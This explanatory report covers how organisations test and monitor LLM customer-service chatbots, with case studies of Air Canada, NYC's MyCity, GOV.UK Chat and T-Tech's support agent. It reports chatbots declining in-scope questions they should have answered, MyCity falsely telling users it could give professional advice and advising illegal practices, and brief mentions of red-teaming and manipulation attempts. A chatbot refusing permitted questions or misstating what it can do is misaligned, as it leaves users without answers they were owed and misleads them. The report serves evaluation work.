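# Testing and monitoring a chatbot's answers before and after launch, with expert review of samples

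## How a chatbot's answers are tested, and where expert reviewers come in

A customer-service chatbot answers questions that an organisation's customers type into a website or app; public bodies run similar ones for citizens. Many now use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that writes an answer word by word and may answer the same question differently each time. Nobody at the organisation reads an answer before the customer does, so the organisation must judge before launch, from a limited number of trials, whether the answers will be good enough. It must keep judging them after launch because the questions, the model and the facts all change. Software can do part of this work, but the rest needs domain experts, people who know the subject or the business rules well enough to judge whether an answer is right.

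### What happens to a question

Suppose a bank's customer asks the chatbot, "Can I pay off my loan early, and what will it cost?" In a typical system, a separate check called an input guardrail screens the message before it reaches the model. It can block abuse, attempts to manipulate the model, and requests outside the chatbot's scope, meaning the subjects and kinds of request the organisation allows it to answer. The loan question passes, and the system searches the bank's approved documents for the passages that best match it, say two paragraphs of the loan terms. The model receives the question, the passages and some standing instructions (the prompt), and writes an answer from them. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An output guardrail then checks the draft, perhaps for personal data or investment advice, and either releases it to the customer or substitutes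 a refusal. The system logs the whole exchange.

Any of these steps can fail on its own. If the search returns the wrong paragraph, even a faultless model will write a wrong answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) therefore recommends testing retrieval and generation separately. The University of Notre Dame's guide for staff who run its chatbots asks testers to record a cause for every failure: missing content, wrong content, content the system did not find, or bad instructions. The university expects most failures to be content problems.

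### Two failures

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and claimed the reduction, but did not get it.

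The dispute went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. Rivers also did not say what testing would have amounted to reasonable care.

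The second failure did involve a language model. In October 2023 New York City (2023) launched a chatbot on its MyCity portal, offering business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In tests reported in The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, from March 2024, the chatbot said that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, restaurants could refuse cash and employers could take workers' tips. All three are illegal in the city, with narrow exceptions. Ten Markup staff members asked the voucher question and all got the wrong answer, although the chatbot had once given a colleague the right one.

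The city left the chatbot online and strengthened the warnings around it, advising users to double-check its information and not to treat it as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). Telling users to double-check is close to the defence that Rivers had rejected seven weeks earlier, though under another country's law.

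In January 2026 the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said the chatbot was "functionally unusable", cost around half a million dollars and could be cut to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In October his administration proposed a rule that would require private companies to offer customers a person to talk to and to keep automated systems from repeatedly giving incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

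### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A chatbot can't be tested like a loan calculator, where a programmer enters an amount, a rate and a term, and checks that the monthly payment is right to the cent. Customers can ask a chatbot anything, in any wording. Several answers can be right, so a program that compares the reply with a stored text, character by character, will mark a good paraphrase as an error. And much of what people expect of a good answer, such as how long it should be, isn't written down anywhere.

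Answers can also vary when a question is repeated or slightly reworded. For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked the MyCity chatbot whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from the property line. The chatbot replied that it had no information, but when they asked again in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. When they asked about summer camps, whether they got a useful reply depended on where the word "kid" appeared in the question.

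Some of this variation is deliberate. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks among the likely ones by chance. Even when operators set the model to always pick the most probable word, the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced this remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service, affects the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. Thinking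 Machines sent one large model 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Changing the number or version of the graphics chips can have a similar effect, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

One right answer in a test proves little, because the chatbot may get the same question wrong the next time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, shows that a system that succeeds at a task in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). A chatbot that passed last month may also behave differently today, because suppliers update their models, sometimes without announcing it.

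### What counts as a good answer

Reviewers need more than one measure to judge an answer. An answer is correct if its facts and reasoning are right, and complete if it leaves out nothing the customer needs. It is grounded if the retrieved documents support every claim in it, and in scope if it keeps to topics the organisation allows the chatbot to handle.

An invented answer to the loan question shows how these come apart. Say the retrieved passage allows full repayment at any time, for a charge of 1% of the amount repaid, or 0.5% if the loan has less than a year to run. The chatbot replies with four sentences:

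| Sentence in the reply | Correct? | Grounded? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can repay in full at any time. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The standard charge is 1% of the amount you repay. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| You can cancel a new loan within 14 days without this charge. | Yes, under another of the bank's documents | No | Yes |
| Paying off the loan is the best use of your savings. | Impossible to tell | No | No, this is personal financial advice |

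The reply is also incomplete. A customer with eight months left and £4,000 to repay would expect to be charged £40, but the bank will charge £20.

A common measure of groundedness, which Commey sets out, divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims. Here that gives two out of four, or 50%. The sentence about cancellation is true, but it counts as unsupported because the model did not get it from the passage provided. The customer cannot trace it, and the next claim that arises this way may be false. The opposite fault, a claim that is grounded but wrong, is harder to catch. The second sentence would have this fault if the bank raised its charge last week and nobody updated the document. Software that compares answers with documents would pass it, but someone who knows the bank's current charges would notice the error.

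A chatbot can also get its scope wrong in two ways. It can give an off-scope answer, which deals with a request it should have declined or passed on, or it can decline a request it should have answered. The MyCity chatbot also had the second problem. When asked about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, it replied that its knowledge was limited to city government topics, even though all three are city government topics. It left 23 of 48 questions unanswered that the city judged it should have answered. A chatbot that declined everything would never give an off-scope answer, so a test has to include questions the chatbot should answer as well as questions it shouldn't.

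### From the question set to live monitoring

Testing usually starts with a fixed set of questions and, for each, a note of what an ideal answer contains. University of Notre Dame staff are to collect 50 to 100 questions in users' own words, including bad spelling. At least 15 to 20% should be awkward cases: questions outside the scope or just beyond its edge, abusive messages, hints of a personal crisis, and questions about the chatbot itself. Questions about the chatbot would have caught MyCity's reply about professional advice. Subject experts rate each answer correct, thin, wrong or harmful. A single harmful answer blocks the launch, which makes it a critical error, one the organisation has defined in advance as serious enough to count against release. The guide requires the pass mark to be set before anyone knows the results, because a mark chosen afterwards "drifts to match whatever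 you got". Anthropic adds a test of the questions: two domain experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict on an answer.

The team then runs the set again after every change, to find answers that used to be right and no longer are. This is called a regression test, and it is useful because even a harmless-looking change meant to improve a chatbot can make its answers worse. When Commey added generic rules to the prompt of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of answers with the required citations and content fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. This test covered only thirty questions and one small model, so it gives little indication of how large such a drop would be elsewhere.

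The next step is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the chatbot ignore its instructions, go off topic or invent facts. The Comptroller's auditors recommended this for MyCity. The city's technology office replied that it already did red-teaming and produced a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

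A pilot follows, in which a small group uses the chatbot for a week or two and asks questions the testers didn't anticipate. After the full launch, staff monitor the chatbot by reading logs, tracking complaints and refusals, and watching for drift, a change over time in the questions, the system's behaviour or the facts it should report. They may also run an A/B test, which assigns each user at random to one of two versions of the system. Monitoring shows how people use the chatbot, but staff find problems this way only after customers have encountered them.

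Cost largely decides who scores the answers. By Commey's rough figures, human review of a thousand answers costs $1,000 or more and takes days. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to score another model's answers against written criteria (a rubric), takes hours and costs $10 to $50. It therefore makes sense to divide the work. Before launch, experts write the ideal answers and the rubric, score the first full runs of the question set, and review what the attacks and the pilot bring up. The judge scores the repeated regression tests and most of the live traffic, once someone has measured how well its scores agree with the experts'. After launch, the experts score samples, partly to check whether the judge is still reliable.

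### Random and flagged samples

How the team picks those samples determines what the scores mean. A random sample is drawn by chance from all traffic, so its error rate estimates the overall error rate, and the estimate becomes more precise as people review more answers. A flagged sample contains answers that a filter, a judge or a user has marked as suspect. Reviewing flagged answers is a faster way to find errors to fix, but their error rate is not a reliable estimate of the overall rate.

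The argument over MyCity's quality went wrong on this point. In July and August 2025, users asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 negatively. The New York City Comptroller reported that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied. The technology office put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly 50 out of 2,200. Neither figure is an error rate, because the first covers only people who chose to give feedback, which Anthropic warns is "sparse and self-selected", and the second treats every unrated answer as satisfactory.

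The office also claimed accuracy above 95%, but it had divided by the number of prompts recorded. When the auditors divided by the number of questions asked, the rates for August fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%. Those rates still relied on the office's own weekly reports, which listed no inconsistent answers for a month in which the auditors' tests found that the chatbot answered the same question differently when asked again. If people who know the city's rules had scored a random sample of the answers, the office and the auditors would have had an error rate to discuss.

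## GOV.UK Chat: expert scoring from prototype to public launch

Experts have scored the answers of GOV.UK Chat, a similar chatbot run by the British government, since its first prototype. It answers questions about tax, benefits, visas, driving and other public services using the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. The Government Digital Service, which runs the website, built the first version in 2023 and released the chatbot to users of the GOV.UK phone app in spring 2026. It reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90% over that period. It has published a good deal about how it tested the chatbot, but less about how it arrived at those figures.

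### From prototype to pilots

The team built the prototype in July 2023 and tested it in five phases of about two weeks each. The first three were internal and included red-teaming by colleagues from across government. A dozen users tried the chatbot in the fourth phase, and the team invited 1,000 people to the fifth. In each phase, experts assessed the answers together with the GOV.UK pages the system had retrieved.

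Users rated the prototype more highly than experts did. Nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the answers useful, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). But when experts scored a sample for accuracy and completeness, the answers fell short of what the team expected of GOV.UK. In a few, the chatbot presented false information as fact, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, which is a good reason not to rely on users' ratings alone.

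The decision to build a version for a public pilot came in February 2024, according to the team's *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024). The pilot began on the website in November 2024. The team linked to the chatbot from selected pages for businesses and admitted people from a waiting list. Specialists at the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), scored the accuracy of successive versions, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The team also compared the chatbot's answers with examples written by content designers, who write and edit government guidance.

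A second public pilot, in October 2025, put the chatbot into a test version of the iPhone app for four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the sizes of both pilots.

| Stage | Users | Questions | Model writing the answers | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited test, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not published | GPT-3.5 Turbo | A sample, size not published |
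| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| First seven weeks after release, from 26 March 2026 | Over 7,800 | Over 15,000 | A Claude model | Not published |

The 1,084 pairs are about 4.5% of the questions in the web pilot. The team calls that review "manual evaluation". For the app pilot it uses the vaguer term "answer quality analysis", so people may have scored all 1,338 answers, or software may have scored some.

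### Six criteria and three kinds of check

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists the six criteria the team settled on after the early tests. The first three, groundedness, factual accuracy and factual completeness, are those already applied to the loan answer, with GOV.UK as the reference for facts. The fourth, relevance and answer rate, requires answers to address the question and the chatbot to handle out-of-scope questions correctly. Reliability means consistent performance and answers, and reputational safety means limiting the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

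Each change to the chatbot had to aim to improve at least one of these without harming the others. The team also ruled out fixes for particular questions. The guidance covers so many subjects that such a fix would not improve the other answers, and would make the chatbot look better in tests than it is.

The team checks the criteria in three ways, which it calls pillars: automated evaluation, manual evaluation and automated live monitoring. Automated evaluation uses stored questions paired with ideal answers, and questions paired with the category the system should sort them into. A program called *govuk-chat-evaluation* tests each component separately by comparing its output with the expected output. An LLM judge scores the written answers, partly on factual precision (how much of what the answer states is right) and factual recall (how much of what it should state is there).

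A test by Ruby Flanagan of the consumer organisation Which? shows why the team needs to score both precision and recall. After the launch, she asked the chatbot about tax on rental income. It correctly answered that landlords pay income tax on rent, that the first £1,000 is tax-free, that certain reporting limits apply, and that new landlords must register by 5 October. It left out that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses, that mortgage interest is not a simple expense, and that new digital reporting rules had come in for those earning more than £50,000, so a landlord who followed the answer could still get their tax return wrong. If an ideal answer consists of these seven points, precision is four out of four, or 100%, and recall is four out of seven, or 57%.

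For the manual evaluation, content designers and subject specialists from several departments assess answers against a written quality framework, and analysts read conversation logs to find out why answers fail. Departments can also try the chatbot through a test web page, according to *Support GOV.UK Chat*. The manual evaluation also includes red-teaming, and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, took part in it. The team counted 508 attempts in the two pilots to trick the chatbot into a harmful or inappropriate reply, and says its guardrails stopped them all. That count would not include any attempts that neither software nor staff recognised.

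Live monitoring tracks conversations with real users and flags possible safety or quality problems for people to review. Because these conversations are selected for suspected problems, they cannot show how common errors are. Whenever a department publishes or edits a page, the publishing software sends the new text to the chatbot's search index. The ideal answers used in the tests do not update automatically, so someone has to revise them when guidance changes or the tests will start to penalise correct answers.

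### Questions the chatbot does not answer

The Government Digital Service's main reported results are 90% accuracy "across all topics" and an 88% answer rate for in-scope questions. A chatbot can raise its accuracy by declining difficult questions, but this lowers its answer rate.

A component called the question router first uses a language model to work out what the user wants and pick a response from a fixed set. It treats "Hi, how are you?" as a greeting, and handles a request for advice differently from a question that GOV.UK can answer. Where the published guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot can give a partial answer and point to the nearest relevant page. It can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. The team added this after the web pilot, when some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their questions. Finally, the output guardrail can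 still withhold the answer. Guardrails against off-topic requests have their own error rates, which a team has to measure separately.

In the same Which? test, Flanagan asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, and the chatbot replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On the third attempt, it said that its response had not met its content guidelines and suggested rephrasing. Flanagan did so and still got no answer. GOV.UK publishes guidance on inheritance tax, including the rules on gifts, so the chatbot could have given a partial answer that set out those rules without recommending anything.

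Such a refusal lowers the 88% answer rate only if reviewers classify the question as one about published rules. If they classify it as a request for advice, it is out of scope and does not count. The team reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions, half of the 2,670 that people asked in the app pilot. It has not said whether the other half were all out of scope, or how reviewers decided which questions were in scope.

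Suppose the 90% accuracy rate and the 88% answer rate describe the same 100 questions. The chatbot answers 88 of them, about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately. Now suppose the team makes it more cautious, and it declines ten more doubtful questions, five of which it would have answered accurately and five inaccurately.

| Out of 100 in-scope questions | Using the reported rates | More cautious version |
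|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 79 | 74 |
| Inaccurate answers | 9 | 4 |
| No answer | 12 | 22 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 90% | 95% |

Accuracy rises by five points, although five fewer people get an accurate answer. That may be a good exchange if the five avoided errors would have cost people money, but a poor one if those errors were just missing details. The people the chatbot turns away also have to look elsewhere. The team was still exploring features such as a handover to a department's own support staff, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025).

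### What the 90% rests on

Assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The Government Digital Service says that an "inaccurate" answer often deals with some parts of a question but not others. The rental-income answer would probably be rated inaccurate, although every statement in it was right. A less strict definition of accuracy could therefore have produced a figure above 90%.

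It is harder to tell which answers the assessors scored. The 90% could come from the app pilot, the stored test questions or a mixture. A random sample of 1,338 questions from the pilot would estimate how often real users get an accurate answer, with a margin of error below two percentage points. A stored test set would measure performance only on the questions its writers chose. The source of the starting figure of 76% is also unclear, because the team describes it only as its "earliest benchmark". The web pilot dealt with business questions, while the later figure covers all topics, and in the meantime the team had changed the model, the search and the handling of questions. The chatbot has very likely improved, but the two scores, 14 points apart, may not be comparable.

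Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers. The team has not published how many answers each scored, how often the LLM judge agreed with the experts, how often two experts agreed with each other, or who settled their disagreements. These details matter at this level of accuracy because, if reviewers disagree about one answer in ten, the rule for settling disagreements could change the result by several percentage points.

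The team also doesn't say how serious the remaining errors are. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, a commentary by an advisory firm, makes this objection and describes a test by The Times. The newspaper asked what would happen to a parent's tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that the parent would stay eligible and that no upper income limit affected them at that level. But eligibility ends once a parent's adjusted net income, which can differ from salary, goes over £100,000. This parent would be exactly at the limit, so the conclusion could be right, but another small pay rise would make them ineligible. An error like this counts as one inaccurate answer, the same as a missing web link. Reviewers could distinguish the two with a separate rating for harmful answers, like the University of Notre Dame's.

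Ministers have claimed more than the published evidence shows. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", but the pilot results include no scores for human advisers. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, cited "independent evaluation" of the chatbot's effectiveness without naming the evaluator (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The team says that its chatbot beats widely used consumer AI assistants on questions about government, but does not give those assistants' scores.

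### An outside benchmark

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) published a test of those assistants in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. They built a set of 22,066 questions and answers called CitizenQuery-UK and used part of it to test eleven general-purpose models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The project came from the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, and partners in the United States. They did not test GOV.UK Chat, which looks up current guidance before answering. The models they tested had no search tool and answered from what they had learned in training.

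A language model wrote the questions and expected answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, phrasing the questions like requests for help on internet forums. To score a reply, software splits it into separate claims, and a small LLM judge decides whether the expected answer supports each one. If the expected answer contains 10 facts and the reply makes 16 claims, 12 of them supported, precision is 12/16, or 0.75. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, capped at 1, so here it is 1. The final score, F1@K, combines the two as 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1), or 0.86.

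The models' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Each model's median was higher than its average, because most replies scored well and a minority scored very badly. The Open Data Institute's list of errors includes one model telling a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available, and another saying that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order.

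These scores cannot confirm or refute GOV.UK Chat's 90% figure, because the British team counts answers that pass a strict standard, while F1@K gives partial credit. F1@K can also miss the kind of omission that matters most in tax and benefits. Its recall measure counts supported claims, not how many expected facts they cover, so a reply can get full marks even if it states the general rule in several ways and leaves out the exception.

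The judge may also have accepted too many claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.87, although its replies made about 17 more claims than the expected answers did. If an expected answer had 10 facts, the reply would make about 27 claims, and the judge would have to accept about 21 of them to give a score of 0.87. Ten facts can hardly support 21 claims unless the model repeats itself. Majithia and colleagues checked 100 outputs from the scoring process by hand and reported close agreement with people, but gave no agreement rate for this step.

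The eleven models in the benchmark declined to answer between 0% and 1.6% of the questions, even though they had no access to the guidance. GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. The questions and definitions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the British team accepted many refusals to avoid wrong answers.

### After the release

The chatbot became available to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026, which gave the team time to watch how people used it before the official launch on 14 May. By then it had handled more than 15,000 questions with "the same level of performance" as in the app pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The team gave no new accuracy figure and did not say how many answers experts had scored since the release.

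In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, ran its own test by asking the chatbot common tax questions. The chatbot explained well whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return. But it also said that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) puts accuracy on tax below the official 90%, but it relies on a much smaller sample and gives no figure.

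LITRG's result doesn't contradict an accuracy figure averaged across all topics, but it suggests that the team should publish accuracy by topic, since tax is one of the three subjects people ask about most. The chatbot's sources may be part of the problem. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), a later summary of the test, notes that the chatbot draws on general guidance and not on HMRC's manuals, which explain the tax rules in much more detail.

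Once the chatbot is live, the user is the only person who sees most answers before acting on them. *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's October 2025 transparency record for the app pilot, treats this as a safeguard. Under "Human review", it describes users seeing which pages an answer came from and following the links to verify it. But someone who asks about capital gains tax usually doesn't know the rule, so they are badly placed to notice when the answer leaves it out. The record covers expert review separately, under model performance.

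In its research, the team found it hard to make users cautious about the chatbot's answers. Some people believed that answers could only be wrong if they had phrased the question badly, that information from GOV.UK could not be wrong, or that they would spot any mistake. After several rounds of redesign, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The current version opens with three screens, one of which asks people to check answers against the sources. The team still called the chatbot experimental in August 2026, in the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

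Even a user who knows about the risk may stop reading too soon. When LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter fuel payment, the chatbot began by answering no. Further down, it suggested checking whether total income, which includes income other than the pension, was above the £35,000 threshold.

The warnings also affect who pays for a mistake. Users who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax, and may owe a penalty too. Which? says HMRC may be bound by its own incorrect advice only if the taxpayer could reasonably rely on it and enforcing the law would be extremely unfair. It thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to get a penalty overturned, because the app keeps telling people to check. The customer in the Air Canada case was better protected, because the tribunal did not expect customers to double-check.

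## T-Tech's customer-support agent: blinded review against a 5% error limit

GOV.UK Chat's published figures do not show how many of its errors were serious. T-Tech, the AI research unit of Russia's T-Technology Group, would release a customer-support agent only if experts found critical errors in fewer than 5% of the conversation segments they reviewed. T-Technology Group includes T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff, which has no branches, according to AK&M's *T-Bank launches Chinese-language support and ATMs* (2026).

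*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent and its tests. The agent answers questions about a referral programme in which customers earn a bonus for bringing in friends. A customer might ask why a bonus has not arrived, or whether a friend who applied without the referral link still counts. The agent can look up the customer's applications and search the programme's rules, but it cannot change anything. It can answer, ask a question, pass the customer to a human operator, or send the customer back to the general menu if the subject has changed. It replaced a bot that followed hand-written dialogue paths, and T-Tech wanted it to close more conversations without an operator.

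### Five hundred past conversations

T-Tech first tested its candidates on 500 conversations, picked at random from those that the old bot had failed to finish and a human operator had taken over. Each conversation stopped at the customer's last message, and the candidate produced one reply using a copy of the customer's records from the time of the chat. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, flagged a written answer if it made a claim unsupported by what the agent had looked up, distorted or contradicted that evidence, or broke a service rule. One rule restricts telling an invited friend how much the inviter will earn, so the judge could flag a true answer.

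The operators' original replies could not serve as an answer key. Another AI agent checked 2,760 of these replies claim by claim and found that the sources available to the support agent fully supported only 74.8% of the claims. About half of the rest concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in those sources. The operators seem to have been wrong in at most about 5% of the examples a developer inspected.

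Three of the candidates were versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, each trained differently. The imitation candidate was trained on answers written by GPT-5.5. During training, the style candidate was rewarded partly for writing like a human operator, and the evidence candidate mainly for making claims that its sources supported. The judge flagged 13.6% of the imitation candidate's answers, 23.5% of the style candidate's and 8.6% of the evidence candidate's.

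T-Tech also measured the answer rate, as the GOV.UK team did. The imitation candidate gave a written answer in 60.2% of conversations and the evidence candidate in 88.9%. Out of 500 conversations, that makes about 41 flagged answers among 301 for the imitation candidate and about 38 among 445 for the evidence candidate. However, a second LLM judge rated the evidence candidate as addressing the customer's need in only 71.5% of conversations, against 80.4% for the imitation candidate.

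The developers had compared many versions on the same 500 conversations, so the winner's score could have been partly luck. They therefore tested the imitation and evidence candidates on another 500 conversations, logged two weeks later. The judge flagged 11.2% of the imitation candidate's answers and 7.1% of the evidence candidate's, about the same gap as before.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. T-Tech had three other models score the evidence candidate's original answers, and they flagged 9.5%, 1.7% and 1.5% of them. All four judges rated the imitation candidate worse, so the test is useful for choosing between the two, but it cannot measure how many answers are wrong. Before the live trial, specialists also read the agent's responses in 20 conversations to look for erratic or harmful behaviour. A check of that size has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a fault that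 affects one conversation in twenty.

### How the assessors work

T-Tech's own professional assessors judge the live conversations. They train in the subject, then must pass a test on examples with known verdicts. T-Tech draws the conversations at random from each system's traffic over the same period, regardless of how they ended or whether anyone suspected an error, and mixes them together. The assessors see each conversation and the customer's records, but not which system answered or how the LLM judge scored it. They mark errors by category and note whether each is critical. A category counts only if at least three of five assessors choose it.

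Hiding which system wrote an answer keeps assessors from going easier on the version they expect to be better. This probably works well for comparing two language models, but may work less well for comparisons with the old bot, because an experienced assessor might recognise its prewritten replies.

Stoianov and colleagues do not give their definition of a critical error, but a review form from the company's quality department gives some idea of it. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, used the form to assess an earlier T-Tech system. The form separates misinformation with "critical consequences" from misinformation without them, and makes the same distinction for omitted information the customer should have received, unclear explanations and failures to escalate a case. The assessor therefore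 has to judge what a mistake could lead to. For example, a wrong bonus date might be harmless to one customer but cause another to miss the bonus.

People disagree on such judgements, which is the reason for using several assessors. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the correlation between two experts' ratings of relevance was only 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, estimates how reliable the average of *k* raters is if the correlation between two of them is *R*:

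*k* × *R* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *R*)

For three experts this gives 0.71, and for five it would give 0.81. The benefit of adding experts depends on what they are rating. For consistency, a single expert already reached 0.90, and three reached 0.96.

Five readings of one segment also take time that assessors could spend on four more segments. With a fixed budget, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) got more stable results from rating many documents once than from rating half as many twice. But *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that studies need more raters once they account for each rater's habits, which carry over from one item to the next. A strict assessor who reads all 700 segments alone will raise the overall measured error rate. Several readings per segment seem worth the extra time when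 a release decision depends on a few critical errors.

### Nine days with real customers

T-Tech then tested five systems for nine days, randomly assigning each of 19,118 customers to one of them. Assessors reviewed 800 conversations for each of the three trained candidates. The brackets below give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates compatible with the sample.

| System | Closed without an operator | Change in operator time per customer | Critical errors |
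|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 63.3% | – | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | Not published |
| Imitation candidate | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% (2.1–4.6%) |
| Style candidate | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% (1.8–4.1%) |
| Evidence candidate | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% (0.4–1.8%) |

All three trained candidates stayed under the 5% error limit, and the evidence candidate scored highest of the three on both quality and automation. It made critical errors in about seven of 800 conversations, compared with 25 for the imitation candidate. GPT-5.5 closed slightly more conversations, but T-Tech wanted a model it could run itself, to control costs and avoid depending on an outside supplier.

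The style candidate had looked more helpful before the trial. T-Tech had an LLM judge compare its answers with the evidence candidate's, using templates based on operators' replies. Leaving out ties, the judge preferred the style candidate 74.2% of the time. The team had checked this judge against people's choices on 1,500 pairs of answers. But with real customers, the style candidate closed fewer conversations and saved operators much less time. Resemblance to a good operator was therefore a poor predictor of whether the agent could do an operator's job. The trial does not prove that operators' style caused the weaker results, because the two candidates' training also differed in other ways.

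In the same 800 conversations, assessors also looked for factual claims that the agent's sources did not support, whether or not the error was critical. They found such claims in 0.6% of the evidence candidate's answers, compared with the offline judge's total of 8.6%. The traffic and definitions differed. The offline set contained only conversations that the old bot could not finish, and the judge's total included distorted evidence and broken rules. The judge flagged statements from outside the evidence in 0.8% of answers, close to the assessors' 0.6%. For the imitation candidate, the judge's figure was 6.0% and the assessors' was 5.0%.

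This suggests that much of the gap, but probably not all, arises because the judge and the assessors counted different things. The judge found distorted evidence in 8.0% of the evidence candidate's answers. An agent might read that a status changes within 96 hours and tell the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. The sources do not support that claim either, so assessors should have marked it. Either such errors were much rarer in live traffic, or the judge was too strict, or the assessors missed some. The judge also rated the style candidate far below the imitation candidate, while assessors found critical errors about equally often in both.

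### The test against the old bot

For the next eight days, T-Tech ran an A/B test of the evidence candidate against the old bot. The new agent closed 80.8% of its 17,745 conversations without an operator, and the old bot closed 63.3% of its 17,552. Customers sometimes give up without an answer, so the team also counted repeat contacts within 48 hours, which followed 28.9% of the new agent's conversations and 34.1% of the old bot's. The new agent is therefore unlikely to have raised its automation rate merely by ending conversations early.

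Experts reviewed 747 interactions from the two systems and found at least one consultation error in 9.3% of the new agent's interactions and 25.9% of the old bot's. Most of the improvement came from a drop in actions that did not fit the customer's need, from 17.1% to 1.5%. Advice that did not fit the need rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, although the difference could be due to chance. The other published categories cover irrelevant or unnecessary questions and failure to respond to a customer's frustration. No published category covers false information, so the lower overall error rate is only weak evidence that the new agent was more accurate.

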